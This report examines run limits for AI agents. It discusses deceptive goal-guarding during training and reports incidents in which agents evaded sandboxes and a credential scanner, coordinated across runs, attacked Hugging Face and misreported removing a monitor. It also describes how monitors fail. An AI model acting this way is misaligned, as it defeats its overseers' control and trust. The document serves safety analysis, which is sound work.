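The second route needs no mistake by the developer. Suppose a capable model happens to have a long-term goal during training. It is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it after training. Low scores would lead to updates that might change the goal, so the model has a reason to score well. By this reasoning, almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to score well, while very few short-term goals would, mainly the goal of scoring well itself. Which kind of goal training produces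 is a messy empirical question, according to the reply's author, who put the chance at about 25% that this becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

Shortening the episodes doesn't prevent this, because the model scores well on episodes of any length. Behavioural tests don't expose the goal either, as long as the model believes they are part of training. But the model has to reason its way to the high-scoring behaviour, which one participant in the discussion called a disadvantage. A model with a suitable short-term goal can acquire good habits gradually over many episodes, without working out each time why they serve some distant end. The argument also relies on a count of possible goals, with no estimate of how likely training is to find each one, so Thorstad's objection to counting states in the power-seeking theorems applies about as strongly here.

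### Shah's prediction

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, expects less ambitious behaviour from these models. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, he accepted that developers could easily, by accident, train a model to be deceptive. But he doesn't expect them to use year-long episodes, and said they might run reinforcement learning "over a week or a month at most". He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for Google.

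Shah's default prediction is that a model trained this way learns to seek reward within that span, cheating where it can. Taking over the world would be worthwhile only for a model whose goal reached much further ahead. He thinks deception learned on short tasks could generalise to long ones, and that this is plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it, but no argument he has seen shows that it is likely.

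Shah's prediction is compatible with the story of the late penalties. If a model learns to seek reward within the span that training covers, and developers keep adding penalties for things they discover months afterwards, the model will learn to seek reward over months. Shah's reassurance therefore depends on how well the developer controls what counts towards the reward. He and the reply's author disagree more directly about the second route, and specifically about whether to expect a hidden long-term goal or only guard against one.

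The ability experiments give a slight reason not to rely on the default. Kim and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues both found that what a model learns at one length can carry over to longer tasks. A learned way of cheating might carry over too. An agent that learned to weaken a test so that its code would pass ten minutes later could do the same in a run where the payoff comes the next day. Such a habit would fall short of a goal that extends beyond the episode, but it could do similar damage.

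A developer can test for this by running the finished agent for several times the length of its training episodes and giving it a chance to prepare for later. For example, the agent might find a password that it doesn't need today and hasn't been told to collect, but that would make tomorrow's work easier. The developer then compares how often three agents take the password: the one trained on short episodes, the same model before that training, and a version trained on longer episodes. If the short-episode agent takes it as often as the long-episode agent, the reward-horizon limit has not restrained this behaviour. If the short-episode agent leaves it alone, the result is encouraging, but a model hiding a long-term goal would do the same if it suspected a test.

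### Long-term tasks without long training

An agent can also have a long-term aim because somebody gave it one. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its online shop running and reduce the hosting bill by the end of the quarter. The agent's training episodes lasted 30 minutes. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding or a harness, makes up the difference:

1. It saves the instruction in a file.
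2. Every hour, it starts a new session and puts the instruction into the prompt, along with the notes from earlier sessions.
3. The model reads them, decides what to do next and does it.
4. Before the session ends, the model writes down what it did and what remains.

Each session is about as long as a training episode and may never require the model to do anything it didn't practise in training. Together, the sessions make up a three-month project, with no further training.

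*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, separates three easily confused properties. A task has a long horizon if it needs many steps. A model has a long context if it can take in a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information persists between steps or sessions. A model with a modest context can therefore carry out a very long task if the system around it has memory. In the hosting example, memory extends the horizon across sessions. The software can also extend a single task beyond the model's context, for example by summarising the earlier part. If the whole task fits into one context, it needs neither.

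Training an agent on short episodes doesn't remove the knowledge it needs to plan far ahead. Language models learn to predict the next word, yet they know a good deal about how projects, companies and software develop over months. The reply to Barak and Edelman also points out that most planning consists of brief reasoning about the distant future. Working out what has to happen this week for a launch in March takes a few minutes, and an agent can learn to do it well in episodes of that length.

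Carlsmith thinks developers may come to depend on arrangements like this because the alternative is too slow. To train a model on its company's profits over a year, someone would have to let it act, wait a year, assign the reward, and repeat this many times. He doesn't count the resulting agents as schemers in his sense, since training didn't directly shape them towards the long-term goal, but he warns that they could still behave like schemers. From its instruction and some general knowledge, the agent in charge of the shop might conclude that a planned shutdown of its own server would put the quarter's target at risk, and look for a way to avoid the shutdown.

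A reward-horizon limit has no effect on a goal given in the prompt. It may still make the agent's methods safer, because training hasn't reinforced manipulations that take hours to work. The operator controls that goal, and people can read the written instruction, add an end date, state that the agent must accept being stopped, or delete it. Nobody can yet do these things reliably with a goal in a model's weights.

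The notes need as much attention as the instruction because each session works from what the last one wrote. A mistaken remark such as "the backups are no longer needed" can misdirect weeks of work. *The Horizon Gap* lists quiet drift from the original goal among the typical failures of long tasks, and OpenAI has found that instructions can fade during long runs, as a later section describes. A reviewer has to read the agent's standing instruction and notes to find out how far ahead it is working, because the training records contain neither.

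## Setting a limit on unsupervised running

The operator of a finished agent usually has no say in its training but can decide how long it runs before a person checks its work. The operator has to choose what to count, what happens when the count runs out, and how high to set the limit. The number means little without the other two choices. For example, a limit of fifty steps is a much stronger safeguard if it leads to a careful review than if the agent restarts automatically.

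### What to count

Clock time is the natural unit when the worry is that harm will go unnoticed, because it limits the delay before someone looks, but it is a poor guide to how much the agent does. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by a vendor of software-engineering analytics, describes a Claude Code run that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another agent checked on a job every ten minutes and produced nothing. An agent can also do more within the same time limit if its model runs faster, as with the fast mode Anthropic sells for one of its models, which generates output 2.5 times as quickly.

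Some software counts working time instead. The time limit in Docker's agent software adds up only the periods when agents are working, according to *Budget*, the documentation page on its spending limits. Otherwise a session left open during a coffee break could use up its allowance. This makes sense for controlling cost, but an agent that works for two minutes an hour could go 15 hours before reaching a 30-minute limit. An operator who wants someone to look at the work every day needs a limit based on clock time.

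Steps follow the agent's activity more closely, and limiting them suits the risk that errors build up. But one step can be anything from reading a file to emailing every customer. In Anthropic's toolkit, a step can also contain several tool calls. Counting tool calls only partly fixes this, because a single call can run a script that changes ten thousand records.

One remedy is to count only irreversible actions toward the limit. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that had to stop before every irreversible action would stop about once every 125 calls. The estimate depends on how Claude classified each call, and a customer-service agent would take such actions far more often than a coding agent.

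A token limit suits the risk of lost instructions, for the reason given earlier, but tokens are easy to miscount. Docker's limit covers all input and output over the run, and the software resends the prompt to the model at every step. Suppose each exchange adds 2,000 tokens, as in the software-repair set-up described earlier. If the full prompt counts each time, the total passes 100,000 tokens (the limit in one of Docker's examples) during the tenth exchange, when the transcript is only about 20,000 tokens long.

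A spending limit applies one measure to different models and helper agents, and finance departments already understand it. But it doesn't track risk: if a provider halves its prices, a $5 limit allows twice as many steps. Docker's software also treats a model with no listed price as free, so an agent running on a company's own server could work indefinitely without reaching the limit, although the software displays a warning.

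The last candidate is the time a human would take to do the task, as in METR's measurements. This can help an operator decide which jobs to delegate, but software can't count it during a run. Somebody has to estimate it beforehand, and the estimate no longer applies if the agent strays from its task.

Two of the three toolkits in the table set no limit unless the developer adds one. The entries for Anthropic and Docker are based on documentation from August and September 2026. OpenAI's figure comes from a copy of the version 0.6.0 documentation that Tessl, a third party, hosted in late 2025, so developers should check it against the version they have installed.

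| Software | Units on offer | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Steps with tool calls, money | None | The run ends with an error result |
| Docker Agent | Money, tokens, working time | None | The run ends with a message naming the limit |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Turns (passes through the loop) | 10 | The run ends with an error, or returns an answer the developer prepared |

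Whatever unit the limit uses, the operator has to decide which agents' activity counts towards it. If each of ten helper agents gets its own allowance of 50 steps, the group can take 500. Docker's limits avoid this by having all the agents that share a budget draw on the same total. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for very long runs that similarly adds the activity of helper agents to that of the agent that started them.

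The count also needs a clear starting point. Docker's budget covers a whole session, however many messages the user sends, and resets when a new session starts. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a message still waiting when the agent reaches its step limit starts a new turn and resets the count to zero. A program that steadily sends the agent messages could therefore keep it running long past the limit.

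### What happens at the limit

A hard stop suits work the operator can abandon or repeat, such as an experiment on a disposable copy of code. It can do damage if the agent is halfway through moving a database to a new server. For a task like that, the operator should set the limit to take effect before the move starts or make sure the agent can undo a partial move.

Even a hard stop may come late. Docker checks its limits between steps, so a 15-minute limit does not interrupt a two-hour command that started in the fourteenth minute. A separate timeout on individual commands prevents such overruns, and OpenAI's toolkit offers one for some tools.

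A stopped run also has to look different from a finished one. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its Python toolkit, shows how a developer can replace the turn-limit error with a prepared reply, such as a sentence explaining that the agent couldn't finish. A person would understand that reply, but a program might pass it to the next stage as the result. In Docker's test reports, a run that ends at its budget can still count as a pass, with the early stop recorded in a separate field. Anyone counting safe runs has to check that field, because a run stopped after ten steps doesn't show whether the agent would have behaved safely for the next forty.

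A software cap becomes a run limit only if the software asks a person before the agent continues. OpenAI's developer guide, also titled *Running agents*, treats reaching a turn limit as a failure and a request for approval as an expected pause, after which the same run resumes from its saved state. The approval mechanism is therefore a better basis for a checkpoint. A developer who uses the turn limit instead has to write the code that waits for a named person before restarting.

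Someone also has to decide what the agent does if it reaches a checkpoint at two in the morning and nobody answers. The safe default is to stay stopped. Anthropic's toolkit applies this principle to individual tools. In its default mode, it refuses a request to use a tool that needs approval if the developer has provided no way to ask for that approval.

Letting the agent continue under review avoids the wait. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, replaces requests for permission with background safety checks. Anthropic said in a May 2026 update that routine actions go ahead, while the software blocks destructive or suspicious ones and shows them to the user. These checks can catch a dangerous action sooner than an hourly review would. But no person has to renew the run, so they should be used alongside a run limit and can't replace it.

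A middle course is to let the agent keep working when it reaches the limit, but without the ability to change things. Anthropic's toolkit has a planning mode in which the agent can read files and propose changes but can't edit source code without approval. An operator could start the next stretch of work in this mode, so the agent can plan while it waits for review. The reviewer would then see the next plan along with the finished work.

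Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It asked the user to choose between approaches in 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, and asked for approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. These pauses are useful, but an operator can't rely on them as a limit, because the agent decides when they happen.

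### Osogami's rule

One way to choose the limit is to start low and raise it as evidence comes in. Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes a strict version of this as a basis for regulation in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, but the same reasoning can apply to lesser harms.

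Designers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can leave out any that are dangerous on their own. Short combinations of the remaining actions are probably not much riskier than single ones. But nobody can be confident that this is true of thousands or millions of actions that an agent has chosen for their combined effect.

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. In its simplest form, the rule is

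if all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, sequences of T actions are acceptable

The agent may then take up to T consecutive actions without human supervision. If it needs more, it consults someone and continues under close supervision. The evidence for allowing T unsupervised actions has to be empirical and hold for any normal situation the agent starts in.

The two grades of safety prevent the rule from being applied repeatedly without new evidence. Suppose evidence shows that sequences of 49 actions are strongly acceptable. The rule then permits sequences of 50, but classes them only as acceptable. Before anyone can permit 51, new evidence has to show that sequences of 50 are strongly acceptable. With only one grade, a regulator could approve one action and then apply the rule over and over until it permitted a million, without running another test.

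The more general version compares a new sequence x with a known one, y:

x is acceptable if y is strongly acceptable and d(x, y) ≤ ε

Here d measures how different the two sequences are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The simple rule uses the difference in length for d and sets ε to 1. Osogami mentions more detailed measures that compare the actions themselves, but prefers length for regulation because it applies to almost any agent.

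Length is also a useful limit because an agent's software can count it. Many older proposals for safe AI require someone to recognise a dangerous state of the world, which is practical in a small simulation but not on the open internet. Osogami would count actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software or messages to people, and could leave out individual tokens and internal reasoning. When several agents work together, he would count all their actions as one connected graph and extend its permitted size in the same way. He has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

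Taken literally, the rule requires evidence that nobody can collect. An agent with only 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions. Tests can cover only the sequences that a particular agent tends to produce, so a new model, tool or set of instructions can make the old evidence irrelevant. The requirement about starting situations is equally hard to meet. Osogami argues that the starting point may matter little in practice, because its influence fades with time in some mathematical models, but concedes that real environments rarely meet the conditions for this.

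The size of each increase is a judgement too. Osogami compares the rule with limits on the computation used to train a model. His example there treats a tenfold increase as one small step, whereas for actions a small step is a single action. If the risk per action stays constant, much larger increases would be reasonable, since going from 50 actions to 100 would only about double a small risk. Small increases are valuable when the risk isn't constant. If an agent starts to misbehave at its 101st action, raising the limit from 100 to 101 allows one bad action, while raising it straight to 200 may allow a hundred. But small increases require many tests, since 300 test runs at every length from 101 to 200 come to 30,000 runs.

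### What a clean test record supports

Those 300 runs come from a standard calculation. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of a serious failure in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

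| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Agent time if each run lasts 10 minutes | Agent time if each run lasts 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | About 300 | 50 hours | 2.5 years |
| Failure rate below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 5,000 hours | 246 years |

A developer can run many copies at once, so the weekend-long runs in the last column need not take years. Each run still has to last 72 hours, because three hundred clean ten-minute runs don't support any claim about how an agent behaves on the second day.

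A failure rate below 1% may also allow frequent serious failures. An agent that does 50 runs a day could have one about every other day and still meet the standard. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, it could have one about every 200 days. Even that rate would be far too high for the catastrophes that concern Osogami, so test runs alone could never justify calling a sequence strongly acceptable.

If one of the runs fails, the tester can't discard it and carry on to 300. Supporting the 1% claim with one failure takes about 470 runs in total. The tester can instead fix the fault and start again, but the earlier runs don't count towards the new total because they were done with a different version of the agent. The calculation also covers only failures that the tester can recognise. If reviewers miss half of them, 300 runs with no failures found support only the claim that the failure rate is below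 about 2%.

The weakest part is the assumption that every run carries the same risk. Osogami warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a set date, when it is already in use. If all the tests take place before that date, 30,000 runs are no more likely to catch the agent than 300. Raising the limit one action at a time doesn't help either, because the change in behaviour depends on the date, not the length of the run. Setting the test computer's clock forward would catch only the simplest version, since an agent could wait for another sign that testing is over, such as access to real payments.

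The risk can also change without any scheming by the agent. For example, tests in January may not include the tax forms it will handle in April. The operator can reduce this problem by drawing test runs from the work the agent will do, repeating some of them after every change, and continuing to count failures once the agent is in use.

### What task time horizons can contribute

A company that doesn't yet have its own test record may look to METR's task time horizons for a starting point. To see what they imply, suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with time measured as the human time the task represents. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

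0.5^(t/h)

The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

So an agent that succeeds half the time at jobs that take a person 12 hours may be dependable only for ten-minute jobs. The uncertainty in the original measurement also carries over to this estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the confidence interval given earlier implies a 99% horizon of about 1.6 to 18 minutes under the same assumption.

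METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, so an operator can check the assumption of a constant failure rate for a particular model. If the assumption holds, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. If METR's measured ratio is larger, the model is less reliable on short tasks than the table suggests, and an operator who relied on the table would set too long a limit.

The ratio has a large effect on the horizon at high success rates. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. On this curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% and a ratio of 3.1 would have a 99% horizon of about 17 minutes. With a ratio of 5, it would be about 3.5 minutes, and with a ratio of 10, about 20 seconds. Different curves that match at 50% and 80% can also differ widely at 99%, which is closer to the reliability that many operators want.

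These figures refer to human working time, so none of them can go straight into a settings file as a time limit.

More importantly, METR measures whether an agent succeeds at a task, not whether it acts safely. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 100 runs, but reports each failure honestly and does no harm. In two of the 80 successful runs, it completes the task by using a password it had no permission to use. Its success rate is 80% and its rate of serious misconduct is 2%. A more capable model might have a success rate of 95% and a misconduct rate of 5%.

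Task horizons still help operators decide when a review is worth the effort. If an agent completes only half of four-hour jobs, letting it work through an entire job before anyone checks it wastes a lot of effort. A rising horizon is also a reason to reconsider an old limit, because a stronger model can do more, including more damage, in the same number of steps. To find a safe run length, though, operators have to count unsafe actions in their own runs.

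### How long agents run in practice

Usage records show how often a given limit would take effect. The largest published set comes from Anthropic, which analysed millions of interactions in early 2026 with a tool designed to protect users' privacy.

Ordinary Claude Code runs stayed about the same length while the longest nearly doubled, as described earlier. The median run stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The longest runs grew smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

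From mid-January 2026 the longest runs became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of people and projects, or because users went back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, read the same chart as showing a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

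Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, but experienced users may also be giving the agent harder work that needs more correction. As users gain experience, they tend to stop approving every action unless the operator prevents them from switching that requirement off.

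Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This supports using longer runs to get work done, but the study doesn't report how often they caused harm, so it can't show that they are as safe as shorter ones.

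Data from outside Anthropic show a similar median turn length but longer extremes. Jellyfish Research found a median of one minute in its customers' Claude Code records, with 27 minutes at the 99th percentile and 94 minutes at the 99.9th. Its method counts idle gaps and can't record turns shorter than a minute, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. With Claude Opus 4.7, the 99.9th percentile briefly exceeded 150 minutes before settling near 90 by late April 2026. The person was active for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary turns.

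A newer Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. It gives no new running times, but it does count actions. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. The typical figure was about five for novices and twelve for experts. A limit of ten actions would therefore interrupt much ordinary work, while a limit of a hundred would mostly affect unusual runs.

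An operator can do the same calculation with time. Based on the January 2026 figures, a 45-minute limit would have stopped about one turn in a thousand. A company whose developers start 2,000 turns a day would have had about two extra reviews a day.

Anthropic's figures for running time and actions both come from interactive sessions, where a person is at least nominally present. A run limit matters most for non-interactive use, which the newer study leaves out and which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Karten and colleagues report one research run that lasted 85.5 hours, 114 times as long as a 45-minute turn. An operator setting a limit for overnight or scheduled jobs needs to record their lengths separately, because a few such jobs would be hard to notice among thousands of 45-second turns.

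## How limits on running time fail, and what to add to them

In 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using one of its own models because the model kept trying to get around restrictions that earlier models had worked within. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), posted on 20 July, describes what went wrong and what the company changed. It also gives a rough time for one of the failures, which helps in judging what a limit on running time could have done.

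### A model that kept trying

The model could work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use, with monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that restricts what an agent can affect. The new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour.

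In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posting its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

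In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions, built a monitor that follows whole runs, and gave users a better view of what the agent had done. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI published its account several weeks later, it had seen no further serious circumvention.

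### What a shorter run limit would have changed

In the speedrun case, the model took an hour to find the weakness. OpenAI doesn't say how long the model had already been running. If the search began at a random point between checkpoints, a limit of an hour or less would have forced at least one review before the model got out. With a checkpoint every two hours, the chance of a review during the search would have been 50%, and with one every eight hours, about 13%.

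A review would have helped only if the reviewer had read the log as well as the results, since the experiment was going well. In the credential case, reading the agent's comments would have been enough. The reviewer would also have had to end the search, because an agent that restarts with its notes can continue where it left off. A limit based on this one hour may not work for the next model. If a faster agent needs only ten minutes, a checkpoint every half hour would fall during the search a third of the time. Stopping the run at the block, as suggested earlier, works however fast the agent is.

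*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends that evaluators report how many steps an agent takes before its first violation, because this separates agents that fail immediately from those that drift into unsafe behaviour. Existing figures measure different things. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, follows one agent that found it could write to storage shared with other agents and sent them its first message seven hours later. A one-hour limit would have interrupted that agent several times, whereas a limit of a working day might not have interrupted it at all.

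In more artificial tests, many failures come much sooner. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents against an adaptive attacker in scenarios with budgets of four and ten turns. The share of unsafe episodes was 43.3% with four turns and 49.4% with ten. If every turn carried the same risk, the four-turn rate would imply about 76% over ten turns. Most failures therefore seem to come early. Cutting the budget from ten turns to four would have avoided only about one unsafe episode in eight. In a category called long-horizon instability, the rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, so the shorter budget would have avoided about one in five. An agent facing an attacker may fail sooner than one doing ordinary work, and ten turns are few compared with a run of several hours. Still, these results give little support to the idea that agents are safe for a while and then go wrong.

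### Why checking single actions is not enough

Many controls approve or block one action at a time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that such controls miss harm that can't be detected from any single action. For example, reading a database is harmless, and an agent may also have permission to send external email, but doing one after the other may leak confidential data. Blocking all external email would prevent the leak, but it would also keep the agent from doing legitimate work.

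*TRACE* (2026) illustrates three ways evidence of harm can be hard to see in a long run. It can be compositional, with harmless-looking pieces that add up. It can be delayed, so that an early action looks wrong only in light of a later one. Or it can be sparse, with a few warning signs among many ordinary steps. A monitor that sees only the latest exchange may miss all three. Waiting for the complete record solves that problem, but *PASTABench* (2026) points out that a verdict after the run can't prevent the harm.

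*StepGuard* (2026) includes instructions for both kinds of monitor. The step-level monitor checks whether an action exceeds the agent's authorised scope or materially advances a harmful workflow. The trajectory-level monitor assesses what the whole run is based on, whether it serves a legitimate goal and what it actually did, then identifies the first or main unsafe step. The two can work together, since a step-level rule is still the simplest way to block an action the agent should never take.

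### How a trajectory monitor pauses a run

OpenAI's monitor checks the run in progress for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This allows the agent to run for a long time when nothing looks wrong, but it may have to stop after a few minutes if something does.

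By October 2026 OpenAI had expanded the system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, a reviewing model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, a second AI agent investigates and can read transcripts from earlier in the run. For internal use of Codex and for training its most advanced models, OpenAI runs the first review at the end of each turn and whenever the software summarises the agent's earlier work. The company is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart.

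That change matters because a turn can last for hours. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports on an outside test that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran on an earlier version of the system. They found that monitoring could come very late in long turns, and that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found. According to the news report, outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, the system alerts people only during working hours, and those alerts are off for internal Codex traffic. An operator who relies on a monitor overnight needs to know whether it can stop the run by itself.

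False alarms are another problem. Suppose a company has 2,000 runs a day, of which two involve serious misconduct, and its monitor catches both but also wrongly pauses 1% of the others. The staff then deal with about 22 pauses a day, of which about 20 are false. If most pauses are false, staff may learn to press "continue" without looking. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) warns that an overly cautious monitor could interrupt legitimate expert work and that people could rely too heavily on its alarms. OpenAI deliberately made its first version cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

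Users may also be poor judges of the more serious alarms, because they want the task finished. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox or uses somebody else's credentials, a person with no stake in the result should decide whether it continues.

### What the replay tests show

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

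The company gives no counts, so the catch rate is unknown. Its staff built the safeguards after studying these incidents, so the incidents are an easier test than a new kind of failure would be. A replay also can't reproduce the original run exactly, and the model may not attempt the same action again.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one case the safeguards missed, the model had no good reason to connect to other machines under its user's account, or to try to connect to some belonging to other employees, but it did both. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before taking effect. If OpenAI rated the second case as minor because nothing happened, the rating reflects luck more than the quality of the safeguard.

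OpenAI later replayed the July attack that METR investigated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the expanded monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents didn't breach the target's systems until more than 30 hours after that point, so the alert would have left ample time to stop them. But Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published.

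A real case is better evidence because nobody could have fitted the monitor to it beforehand, though a single success doesn't give a catch rate either. In September, a model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a critical blog post, praises the pause but rejects monitoring as a lasting answer for models that keep looking for ways around their restrictions. Catching every attempt gets harder as models become more capable, which is a good reason not to rely on a monitor alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) combines monitoring with alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions.

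### When instructions fade

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When it trained the model specifically to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. The company gives no figures and doesn't say how long the training runs were.

This is a reason not to rely on short training alone. An agent trained only on 30-minute tasks has never practised obeying an instruction it received five hours earlier. Some skills carry over from short tasks to longer ones, but a developer can't assume that obedience to an early instruction does.

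An agent can practise long tasks without a long reward horizon, since MONA already has it practise the whole task. An overseer could let an agent work for five hours and score a late step on whether it still respects the original instruction. OpenAI doesn't say how it assigned the rewards, so its result doesn't show whether scoring steps this way would work equally well.

Evaluations have to be long enough to reveal the problem. OpenAI now wants its tests to be as long as real runs, but its *How we measure alignment* says the company is still expanding its coverage of longer interactions.

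### Many runs that work as one

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough for several days of work. Each agent had its own budget and its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through shared storage. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for information about how the test would be scored.

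Limiting each agent's run did not limit the group as a whole. An agent that had been organising the others gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more budget left, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of agents. Agents with little budget left ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would help the rest. Some agents set up programs to report to the group after their own runs ended. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

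Even if each of 1,200 agents must stop after 45 minutes, together they can do 900 hours of work before anyone reviews them. This group formed by chance, and Osogami has no solution for that case. An operator therefore has to close off unplanned channels between agents, limit the total activity of all agents that share any storage, and be able to stop them all at once. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. METR thinks an outside process probably ended those runs.

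Deleting the messages was not enough. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the shared storage with a clean copy, which erased an earlier message board. Within two days, agents had built another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the research model behind most of the activity had been in training while an earlier board existed. The habit may have been in the model's weights, which clearing a disk does not change.

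### Failures that a log can hide

Restarts are a common way for a run to outlast its limit. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested what a new agent does when it inherits a harmful plan from an earlier agent's saved memory. The new agent attempted the harmful action in 72% of replays where it had the opportunity, and in 32% of replays where the situation didn't suit the plan. In one group of models, 53% of the successful runs hid the action from the user. Every test began with a harmful plan already in memory, so these figures show how well such plans survive a restart, but not how often agents write them.

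When an agent delegates work, a safeguard can be lost without anyone deciding to remove it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which OpenAI kept monitoring an agent but not the new work the agent had launched. In another case, an agent passed a firm monitoring requirement to a helper in looser words, and both then treated it as optional. The first agent later denied having removed the monitor. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

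Scheduled runs can each stay within the limit while the work continues indefinitely. The software that Karten and colleagues describe can start new turns on a timer and keep a session going after the user disconnects. A job that runs for 20 minutes every hour would stay within a 30-minute limit each time but work 56 hours a week without review.

A checkpoint becomes a formality when reviewers approve requests out of habit. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a group of agents can produce more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer given a long text and little time may approve it without really checking it. Careful staff can also misjudge what they see. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using shared storage as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity took the storage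 service down. Reviewers need written rules for when they must end a run, so they don't have to judge each unusual behavior from scratch.

A forced stop can leave work half done. An agent might send half a batch of invoices and be stopped before recording which ones it sent, so the next run sends them again. Warning the agent that time is nearly up gives it a chance to clean up, but the warning could also prompt a last-minute shortcut, as with Pardo and colleagues' robot. It is safer for the surrounding software to record each completed action and undo partial ones.

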